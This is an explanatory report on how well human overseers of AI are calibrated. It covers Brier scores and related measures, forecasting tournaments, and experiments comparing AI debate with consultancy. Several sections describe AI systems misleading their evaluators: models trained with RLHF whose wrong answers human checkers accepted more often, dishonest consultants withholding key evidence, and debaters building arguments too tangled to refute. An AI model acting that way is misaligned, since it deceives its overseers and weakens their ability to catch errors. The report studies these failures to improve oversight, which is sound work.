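# Improving the calibration of human overseers of AI: what forecasting tournaments and debate experiments show

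## What does it mean for an overseer to be well calibrated?

An overseer is a person who judges an AI system's outputs in order to accept, reject or correct them, or to train the system on those judgments. Overseers are well calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the judgments they make with 80% confidence are correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where meteorologists were scoring probabilities of rain by 1950. It now matters in practice for AI safety because AI systems answer many questions that the people checking them could not have answered.

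A reviewer who studied chemistry only at school may have to decide whether an AI system's answer to a graduate-level chemistry question is correct. She can read the system's explanation, look up a term or two and ask a follow-up question before deciding. Her position is not unusual. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond set to lay people recruited online. Individual participants got 38% right, while the AI model GPT-5-mini got 68%.

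*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much of this difficulty they pose. People can do some tasks themselves, such as labelling a photograph, and a system can learn those by copying them. They cannot do others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. The chemistry reviewer's task is harder, since a flaw in the answer may be too subtle for her to notice even with a full explanation. Irving and his co-authors compare this to judging a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far above human level. A much weaker player cannot tell whether the move is good by looking at it.

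### Why the confidence matters as well as the verdict

A reviewer in that position will get many verdicts wrong whatever she does. Her confidence matters because other people and software act on it. An organisation might accept the answers she is sure about, send the doubtful ones to a chemist and leave the hopeless ones unused. Xu and colleagues tested rules of this kind. One rule used the human's answer only where the human's confidence was above one threshold and the AI's was below another, and used the AI's answer everywhere else. Across all their tasks, the best rules raised accuracy only slightly, from the AI's own 68.9% to 69.3%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the confidence figures were a poor guide to which items those were.

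Overseers' confidence can also affect the models trained on their labels. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, had some annotators say yes or no to whether an image showed a cancerous white blood cell, while others stated a probability. The researchers averaged nine judgments per image into a label and trained neural networks to match the labels. This training pulls a network's output towards the label, so overconfidence in the labels can pass into the model. When the researchers first corrected the averaged probabilities for systematic error, the networks were better calibrated on new images than networks trained on uncorrected labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, report a similar result for handwritten digits, where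 models that learned from people's graded labels were better calibrated on the difficult images.

There is a more general reason to ask overseers for probabilities. Many proposals for supervising advanced AI split a hard task into smaller ones and have a person judge each piece. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that these proposals assume one person can judge every piece clearly and correctly, although experts will probably still disagree about some of them. A probability of 55% at least records that disagreement, which a yes or no would hide. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ask their judges for probabilities for this reason, hoping that oversight will "fail gracefully" when an argument is too tangled to follow. That works only if judges become less confident when the argument gets tangled, and it fails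 if a fluent wrong answer can push them to 95%.

### Scoring forty verdicts

Suppose the reviewer judges 40 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. For each question, she picks an answer and states her confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. She says 90% on 20 questions and is right on 15 of them. She says 60% on the other 20 and is right on 12.

By the standard definition, which *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) restates, a judge is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability they use, the things they assign that probability happen that often. The reviewer's 60% answers fit this definition exactly, but she was right on only 75% of her 90% answers, so she is overconfident at the top of her range. She gave only 20 answers at 90%, though, and a judge who is right 90% of the time in the long run would still get 15 or fewer out of 20 right about 4% of the time by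 chance.

The most common overall measure is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The gaps are then averaged, and lower is better. A right verdict at 90% costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one costs (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. At 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The reviewer's total is therefore

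15 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 + 12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36 = 9.0,

which over 40 questions gives a Brier score of 0.225. Her five confident mistakes account for 4.05 of the 9 points, nearly half. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25.

Papers on forecasting tournaments usually report Brier scores twice as large as those above. They use Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question, this counts the same gap once for "yes" and once for "no", so the worst possible score is 2. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a 90% forecast, which scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. Halving these gives the 0.01 and 0.81 above, and all Brier scores from here on are in the halved form. The conversion is exact for questions with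 two outcomes, but not for those with more. An even spread of probability scores 0.4 after halving on a question with five outcomes, compared with 0.25 on a question with two, so tournament averages that include such questions are slightly less comparable with the other scores.

A raw 0.225 is hard to read, and the skill score makes it easier. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general form: the improvement over some reference forecast, divided by the improvement that a perfect forecast would make. With a constant 50% as the reference, this comes to

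skill = 1 − (Brier score ÷ 0.25).

The reviewer's skill score is 1 − 0.225 ÷ 0.25 = 10%. Perfect forecasts would score 100%, and answering 50% every time would score zero. A negative score would mean that her forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time.

When one outcome is more common than the other, measuring skill against a coin, which always says 50%, gives forecasters credit just for knowing the base rate, meaning how often that sort of thing happens in general. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% each time, with no idea which occasions would be wet, would score 0.21, a skill of 16% against the coin. The tournament that Mellers and her co-authors describe included a question about whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian within four months, for which the base rate was roughly 20%. Knowing the base rate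 doesn't help on questions with two answers in random order, so a skill of 16% on those questions is not equivalent to 16% on questions like Brier's.

The Brier score and the skill score with a fixed reference are both proper, which means that judges get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If a judge believes 75% and states p, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is (p − 0.75)² + 0.1875, which is lowest at p = 0.75. Claiming certainty would raise it to 0.25. The Brier score is proper because it squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Without the squaring, the honest 75% would average 0.375 and a claim of certainty only 0.25, so people scored this way would learn to exaggerate.

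### Calibration and resolution

Two judges can reach the same Brier score by different routes, and a standard piece of algebra separates them. Mellers and colleagues write it as

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability.

To compute the parts, group the verdicts by stated confidence. Say that group k holds n verdicts out of N, with stated confidence f and a share o of right answers, and that the share of right answers overall is ō. Then:

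- calibration error is the average of (f − o)², with each group weighted by n/N;
- resolution is the average of (o − ō)², weighted in the same way;
- variability is ō(1 − ō).

Calibration error measures how far the judge's stated confidence is from how often the judge is right. Resolution measures how well the judge's confidence levels separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Resolution has a minus sign because it lowers the score, and a lower score is better.

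The reviewer was right on 27 of 40, or 67.5%. Her calibration error is ½ × (0.90 − 0.75)² + ½ × (0.60 − 0.60)² = 0.011. Her resolution is ½ × (0.75 − 0.675)² + ½ × (0.60 − 0.675)² = 0.006. Variability is 0.675 × 0.325 = 0.219. Before rounding, calibration error minus resolution plus variability is exactly 0.225.

Her overconfidence thus worsens her score more than using two levels of confidence improves it. If she had given the same verdicts but said 67.5% on every question, she would have scored 0.219, a little better than she did. The table compares her with that version of herself and two other judges. It includes the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

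| Judge | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Variability | ECE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer (90% and 60%) | 0.225 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.219 | 0.075 | 10% |
| Same verdicts, 75% in place of 90% | 0.214 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.219 | 0 | 14.5% |
| Same verdicts, 67.5% throughout | 0.219 | 0 | 0 | 0.219 | 0 | 12% |
| 50% throughout, right on half | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0% |

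The judge in the last row, who always answers 50%, is perfectly calibrated on balanced questions but gives no reason to accept one answer over another. Brier wrote in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. A method that improves calibration alone may only have made people timid, so testing whether it helps overseers also requires measuring resolution or accuracy.

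The second row shows how much the reviewer could gain from better calibration. Someone who knew her record could replace each 90% with 75% after the fact, without her learning anything. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution. A perfect repair would raise her skill from 10% to 14.5%. To improve further, she would have to pick the right answer more often or know better which of her answers are shaky.

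The way researchers code outcomes can make the components of the Brier score misleading. Variability is supposed to describe the questions, not the person. Mellers and her co-authors give the example of rain, which is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more. But when the outcome is "the verdict was right", as in the table, variability depends on the judge's own accuracy. Researchers can instead score the probability the judge gives to answer A being correct, from 0% to 100%. If the reviewer's verdicts were split evenly between the two answers, this would leave her Brier score and calibration error unchanged, but variability would be 0.25 and resolution would rise from 0.006 to 0.036. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn of a related problem with mixed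 sets of questions, where the choice of which outcome to call "A" is arbitrary but changes the calibration and resolution figures. That choice doesn't affect the overall Brier score, which is therefore safer to compare across studies.

### ECE, the log score and selective accuracy

Research on machine learning and most research on AI oversight tend to report expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the definition in common use. Verdicts are grouped into bins of similar confidence, and ECE is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the verdicts. For the reviewer this is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0 = 0.075, so her confidence is off by 7.5 percentage points on average. That is easier to grasp than a calibration error of 0.011, which comes from averaging the squares of the same gaps.

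ECE is not a proper score, since always answering 50%, as in the table, earns a perfect score of zero. ECE also depends on how the verdicts are binned. If a judge says 90% and 60% equally often and is right 75% of the time in both cases, the ECE is 0.15 with separate bins. In a single wide bin, the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, and the ECE is zero. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives 15 as the usual number of bins, whereas Michael and colleagues use bins 10 percentage points wide. With few verdicts per bin, chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy, and because ECE ignores their sign, these gaps do not average out. Small differences in ECE between small experiments therefore deserve little weight.

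The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. In base 2, a constant 50% scores −1 and complete confidence in the correct answer scores 0. A right verdict at 90% scores −0.15 and a wrong one −3.32, while a wrong verdict at 100% scores minus infinity. Among widely used scoring rules, the log score is the harshest on extreme overconfidence, and the Brier score is in the middle. The reviewer's average log score is −0.96, barely better than a constant 50%, although her Brier skill was 10%, because the log score penalizes her five confident mistakes more heavily.

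Selective accuracy is the measure closest to how an organisation would use an overseer. It is the accuracy of the verdicts that remain after setting aside those below a confidence threshold, and it is reported with coverage, the share that remains. An expert can take over the verdicts set aside, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) suggests for a task in chemical analysis. With a threshold of 80%, the reviewer keeps half her verdicts, and accuracy rises from 67.5% to 75%. This calculation depends only on how her verdicts rank by confidence, so the same half would remain if she had said 99% and 51%. Calibration matters when someone has to set the threshold beforehand. A manager who wants 90% of accepted verdicts to be right would naturally set the threshold at 90%, but only 75% of them would be right.

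### Tournaments, debates and consultancies

Evidence on how to improve these numbers comes mostly from two kinds of study. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The largest body of data comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average in the first two years, and forecasters could revise as often as they liked. As Merkle and Hartman explain, the organisers averaged a competitor's daily Brier scores on each question, then averaged the results across questions. The final score therefore combines early guesses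 with late forecasts made when the outcome was nearly certain. The Good Judgment Project, which included Mellers and her co-authors, won the contest. It randomly assigned its forecasters to different kinds of training and teamwork.

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports in advance, because each debater is trying to win and so has a reason to point out problems with the other's answer. Similarly, a novice who cannot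 assess a single move in Go can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. Debate relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues state openly and leave to experiments to test.

Researchers running an experiment need to know which answer is correct, so Michael and colleagues changed the debate game by assigning one debater the right answer to a question about a short story and the other a wrong one. The debaters had the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. The judge could question both sides, stated a probability after each round and decided when to stop.

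Consultancy is the comparison condition. The judge faces the same two answers but talks to only one adviser, who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Michael and his co-authors doubled the adviser's word limit so that a round contained as much argument as a round of debate. They intend consultancy to represent a worst case of the usual way of training AI systems on human approval, in which a rater who cannot tell whether a plausible answer is true ends up rewarding plausibility. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) applies the same two formats to claims about COVID-19, a subject on which judges already have opinions.

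In both formats, Michael's judges earned their log score minus 0.05 for each extra round they requested, so they had a reason to stop once they would learn too little from another round. With that penalty, one extra round per question would lower the chemistry reviewer's score from −0.96 to −1.01, which is worse than she would have scored by answering 50% at the start and requesting no extra rounds.

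## How well calibrated are people who judge AI outputs without special help?

Most people who check AI outputs have no debaters or advisers to help them, and experiments mostly find that people judging this way are overconfident. They tend to trust their own view too much when the AI gives only a probability, and to trust the AI too much when it gives a fluent explanation.

### When the AI gives a number and no argument

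Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 American adults to fact-check 30 statements each from a database of Wikipedia claims, about 65% of them true. Participants saw each statement alongside the AI model GPT-4o's probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to be well calibrated, and told participants so. Participants could search the web before setting a slider to their own probability, and they learned the right answer after each statement. A proper scoring rule determined their bonus.

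Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by repeating the AI's verdict every time. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they had knowledge or found information that the AI's estimate didn't reflect. But when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

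Of the statements they rated definitely false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they rated definitely true were false. If "definitely false" means a 0% chance of truth, those ratings have a Brier score of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Treating them as a 29% chance instead would lower the score to 0.21.

People might override a confident AI because they distrust it, or because they overrate their own evidence. To separate these explanations, the researchers used a second experiment with new participants. Some of the judgments in it came without any AI probability, which showed how much people's own information was worth. Comparing these with judgments made alongside the AI's number let the researchers estimate how people combine the two. The simplest version of their estimate is

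log-odds of the answer = 0.8 × log-odds from the AI + 1.6 × log-odds from the person's own information,

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). If the two sources are independent, and true and false are equally likely beforehand, both weights should be 1.

Suppose the AI gives a statement a 75% chance of being true, while a participant's own reading justifies 65% confidence that it is false. If both sources get a weight of 1, the combined probability that the statement is true is 62%. With the participants' weights it is 47%, so she answers "false" and overrules the AI, which is the better source. She trusts the AI slightly too little, but most of the error comes from giving her own evidence too much weight.

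Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1 points. They did not plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines information in the same way. However, the extreme answers point to overconfidence even without that assumption.

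Underreacting to the AI reduces accuracy more as the AI improves. On a sample of the same statements, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search was right 86.4% of the time. If people responded to its probabilities as the 2024 participants responded to GPT-4o's, they would be right 83.0% of the time, so having them make the final decision would lower accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

### When the AI gives an argument and no number

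In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and, in most cases, an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), which participants never saw.

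They measured calibration by ECE and used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Each cell below shows ECE first and AUC second.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
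|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people's confidence on the exam questions was off by 26 to 29 percentage points on average, mainly because it was too high. The choice of questions may explain some of this error. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 63% to 55% and GPT-4o mini's from 85% to 63%. Someone well calibrated on a more typical mix would have looked overconfident on these questions. The low AUCs are harder to explain this way, since the models' internal confidence had much higher AUCs on the same questions.

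The length of the explanation also affected confidence. In a second experiment, people were most confident after long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), less confident after short ones (a median of 24 to 34), and least confident when they saw no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Yet the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence.

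People responded sensibly to wording, and were less confident when the model wrote "I am not sure" than when it wrote "I am somewhat sure". The last column of the table shows simulated results for wording that matches the model's internal confidence. To get them, the researchers kept only the judgments where the wording happened to fit. They also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which overstates the improvement. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried still gives an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, both better than with ordinary explanations.

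Better calibration did not lead to better answers. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could learn that an answer was doubtful without knowing the correct one.

The models in that study are old, but newer experiments also find that AI can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people consult an AI assistant on reasoning puzzles and varied whether its advice was right. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, faulty advice made people less accurate than having no assistant. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that consulting the assistant raised their confidence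 even when it led them to wrong answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after it was gone.

### When training rewards the AI for convincing people

The explanations in those experiments were not designed to mislead. But reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training AI systems on human approval, can reward plausibility over truth, so it might make explanations more misleading by accident.

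In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge model outputs before and after RLHF. For questions about long passages, 35 evaluators had the full passage and three minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could run tests. The models became hardly any more accurate after RLHF, but evaluators accepted more of their wrong outputs. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading questions with one training signal, from 46.7% to 70.2% on those questions with another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programs.

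Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong reading answers with 100% confidence. Wen and colleagues warn that these confidence figures are not true probabilities, because their bonus scheme deliberately discouraged evaluators from reporting 50%.

Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF caused the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the training passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was not given the passage at all. The model being trained could therefore raise its score with answers that sounded right, but it had little chance to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the reading experiments with full passages and a newer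 model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In a reply that accompanies *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defends withholding the passage as a realistic way to simulate human raters who have no time to check long documents.

The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and the problems they found do not invalidate it. The evaluators had the full passage and still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers from models whose training had mostly rewarded plausibility. The experiment is therefore decent evidence about how people cope with a persuasive AI under time pressure, but weak evidence about how often normal training produces one. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds some support to the worry about training. Evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses after RLHF, and in a marketplace scenario the model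 also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language.

### Three errors and their remedies

These experiments show three different errors, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The fact-checkers were overconfident in their own views. Training or practice might reduce this, although Agarwal's participants saw the right answer after every statement and were still overconfident. Moehring, in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, suggests training people to reason better about probabilities and to combine several pieces of information. A statistical correction could also help, but to change verdicts it has to reduce the weight of the person's own evidence relative to the AI's. Moving a final answer of 10% up to 29% improves the Brier score but leaves the verdict as "false". An organisation can get much the same benefit by letting the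 AI decide the cases where it is confident and leaving the rest to people. In the second fact-checking experiment, this gave 74.9% accuracy, compared with 72.3% when people made every decision after seeing the AI's probability.

Overseers who trust fluent answers too much need something that lowers their trust in the wrong answers specifically, such as a check of the quotations or an objection from someone who has looked for flaws. A general warning to be less confident would lower their trust in good answers too. Some of Wen's evaluators were persuaded by invented evidence that they could have checked against the passage with more time. Debate is meant to give overseers objections to wrong answers.

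Confidence that barely varies with difficulty is the hardest of the three to fix by adjusting numbers. A judge who says 75% about every answer would be overconfident by 20 points on the exam questions where GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time, and underconfident by 10 points on the full set of trivia questions, where GPT-4o mini was right 85% of the time. Telling her the accuracy on the exam questions would fix her calibration there, but saying 55% every time would give her a skill score of only 1%. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues did somewhat better than this judge, but their AUCs, near 0.6, were closer to hers than to the models'.

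She lacks information about which answers are likely to be wrong. It could come from other judges, from further evidence or from the model's own confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows that an AI can help people make better decisions when its confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones. The model's confidence scores may still need adjusting first, since *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average. Agarwal's team made that adjustment before showing people GPT-4o's probabilities, and people still gave their own evidence too much weight. Good information about difficulty therefore does not remove the need to correct overconfidence.

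### Where people are not confident enough

A remedy that only lowers confidence would worsen the calibration of people who are already underconfident. In the GPT-4o mini test with matched wording, people's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.111, but a related measure that counts only overconfidence was 0.008. Most of the remaining error was therefore probably underconfidence. The model's internal confidence was also somewhat too low on those questions, and wording based on it seems to have made people underconfident too.

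Radiologists also differ from the fact-checkers in how they weigh the AI's information against their own. They gave the AI's too little weight, according to the abstract of an earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and other co-authors, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). In the same simplified formula, their weights were 0.26 for the AI's information and 0.87 for their own. If a radiologist's own information pointed neither way, an AI probability of 90% would move her only to 64%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it.

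The correction that suits the fact-checkers is to divide the weight on a person's own information by 1.6. The radiologists already give their own information slightly too little weight, so the same correction would cut that weight further, to 0.54, and they would still neglect the AI.

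## Are judges better calibrated after a debate than after a consultancy?

In the three sizeable experiments where people judged both debates and consultancies, judges were better calibrated and more accurate after debates, except when the advisers were a 2023 AI model that argued badly. The remaining miscalibration differed between experiments. Judges who could not read the story under discussion were often underconfident, while judges of claims about COVID-19 were overconfident even after a debate.

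### How an opponent could improve calibration

Irving and his co-authors based debate on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but a consultancy has no opponent to refute the consultant. A consultant who defends a wrong answer can leave out the evidence against it, and the judge may never find out that it exists.

A consultant who can argue convincingly for wrong answers could make a judge overconfident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a consultant argues for the right answer in half of 100 consultancies. He always convinces the judge when he is right, and convinces her 80% of the time when he is wrong. She would be convinced of 50 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so she should be only 56% confident when she is convinced. If she says 80% each time, she is overconfident by 24 percentage points.

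If an opponent discredits three quarters of the convincing cases for wrong answers and none of the cases for right ones, 50 right cases and 10 wrong ones survive. A surviving case then justifies 83% confidence, so a judge who still says 80% is almost perfectly calibrated. But if the opponent could discredit right cases just as easily, 12.5 right cases and 10 wrong ones would survive on average, and a surviving case would again justify only 56% confidence. Debate therefore helps only to the extent that cases for wrong answers are easier to discredit than cases for right ones.

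In this example the judge's calibration improves because more of her verdicts are correct, while her confidence stays the same. An opposing debater might also lower her confidence directly, by giving her reasons for doubt that a consultant would have withheld. That would improve calibration if she was overconfident but worsen it if she was underconfident.

Debates can also end in a stalemate. Barnes and Christiano ran human debates on physics puzzles in 2020 and, according to Michael and colleagues, found that a dishonest debater could make an argument with so many steps that neither side could confidently locate the mistake, although both knew there was one. A well-calibrated judge would stay near 50% then.

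### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In the first human experiments in this line of research, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates in 2022 on questions from QuALITY, a collection of difficult reading questions about long texts. Judges could skim each text for 90 seconds.

Michael and colleagues used the same collection in 2023 but gave the judge no direct access to the text. They chose questions about old science-fiction stories. Most readers had got these questions wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but every reader with unlimited time had got them right. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. By the end of a typical debate, the judge had seen about 3.5% of the story.

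Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debating team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied legal argument. Judges were ranked on a leaderboard, but their hourly pay didn't depend on their scores. They learned the right answer after each session, and the group met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. The judges were therefore unusually practised, and they knew what tricks to expect because they had also taken turns as dishonest debaters.

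Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time, and allowing for differences between judges hardly changes that figure. The consultancy judges did worse even though they saw more of the story, 5.8% on average. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge believed it 40% of the time.

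Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 after debates and 0.17 after consultancies. Some of that difference probably comes from the smaller number of consultancies. Even if judges were perfectly calibrated and spread their answers evenly over five confidence levels, chance alone would give an ECE of about 0.06 for the 154 debates and 0.07 for the 96 consultancies. That difference of about 0.01 explains only a small part of the gap, but the rest is estimated from a few dozen judgments at each confidence level.

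Before the penalty for extra rounds, the judges' log scores were also better after debates, averaging about −0.76, than after consultancies, where they averaged −1.04. Answering 50% every time would score −1. The consultancy judges picked the right answer three times out of four but scored no better than that because they were very confident in some of their wrong answers. If they had put 74% on their chosen answer every time, they would have scored −0.83. The debate judges would also have improved their score, to −0.63, by saying 84% every time.

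Most of the calibration error came from judgments made with high confidence. Judges were overconfident in the 90–100% range in every format, and when they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. This last comparison uses the probabilities that judges gave at every turn, including ones they later revised, so it partly reflects their confidence before they reached a final judgment.

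The researchers began running debates in February 2023 but only developed the consultancy format in June, so the two formats were not run side by side. When the consultancies started, the judges had more practice at debates, which could have favoured debate, but they were also more experienced overall, which could have favoured consultancy.

The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. Judges were right in 78% of the AI debates, with an ECE of 0.16, and in 80% of the AI consultancies, with an ECE of 0.17. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much text per round as the human advisers did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted. Judges also had little need of an opposing debater to expose a dishonest AI consultant. They were right 87% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right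 one.

### Debates between more persuasive AI systems

A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that AI debaters did help judges. The study used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, and stories from the same collection that the judges couldn't see. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of the model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade a judge. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and had the same total word limit.

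The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their decisions best. After initial training, these judges made 2,362 judgments while the researchers refined the experiment. In the final test they made 953 judgments on 47 questions, each about a different story. They got no feedback on their answers after the initial training, so they were in a position closer to that of an overseer working on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

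Judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. In "static" sessions the judge read a finished transcript, and in "interactive" ones the judge could question the advisers. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies in both kinds of session. Being able to ask questions made no difference to accuracy in debates, although one would expect it to help judges resolve their doubts.

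Judges had better Brier scores after debates than after consultancies, and were slightly more confident. As in the invented example above, the opponent seems to have improved calibration mainly by making verdicts more accurate. The judges' mistakes support this explanation. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. A judge in that position cannot easily tell whether the consultant is hiding something or there is nothing to find.

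The remaining error after debates was underconfidence. When the researchers set aside static debates in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the judgments remained, and 94% of those were right. Since 88% of all the debate judgments were right, about 77% of the ones set aside must have been right too, even though the judges were less than 75% confident in each of them. An organisation that discarded these judgments would lose many correct answers, and one that sent them to an expert would spend much of the expert's time confirming what the judge already thought.

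Khan and colleagues also help explain why Parrish's experiments failed. Michael and colleagues had suggested three reasons: the debates were too short for debaters to have to defend their claims properly, judges could not ask questions, and judges could skim the text themselves. But Khan's static debates also had a fixed length and no questions from judges, and they worked. AI judges in Khan's study did best after only one or two rounds. That leaves skimming as the most likely reason. Judges who have looked at the text may pay little attention to what the debaters say about it. If so, debate may add less when overseers can partly check the work themselves.

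The AI advisers in these experiments are all several generations old now. In Khan's tests with AI judges, making the advisers more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies, which suggests that the advantage of debate could grow as models improve. More recent tests with AI judges have had mixed results. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, updated June 2026) reports that debate beats consultancy with current models, but only when the judge is capable enough. In another post, Elasky and Nakasako describe a coding test in which an AI judge endorsed wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw no arguments and 90% of the time after one form of debate.

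### When judges already have an opinion

Michael's team ran debates about the plots of obscure science-fiction stories, so the judges were unlikely to start with strong views. In 91% of the debates, the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%. Overseers often have opinions about what they are checking, and an opponent's objection may then have less effect.

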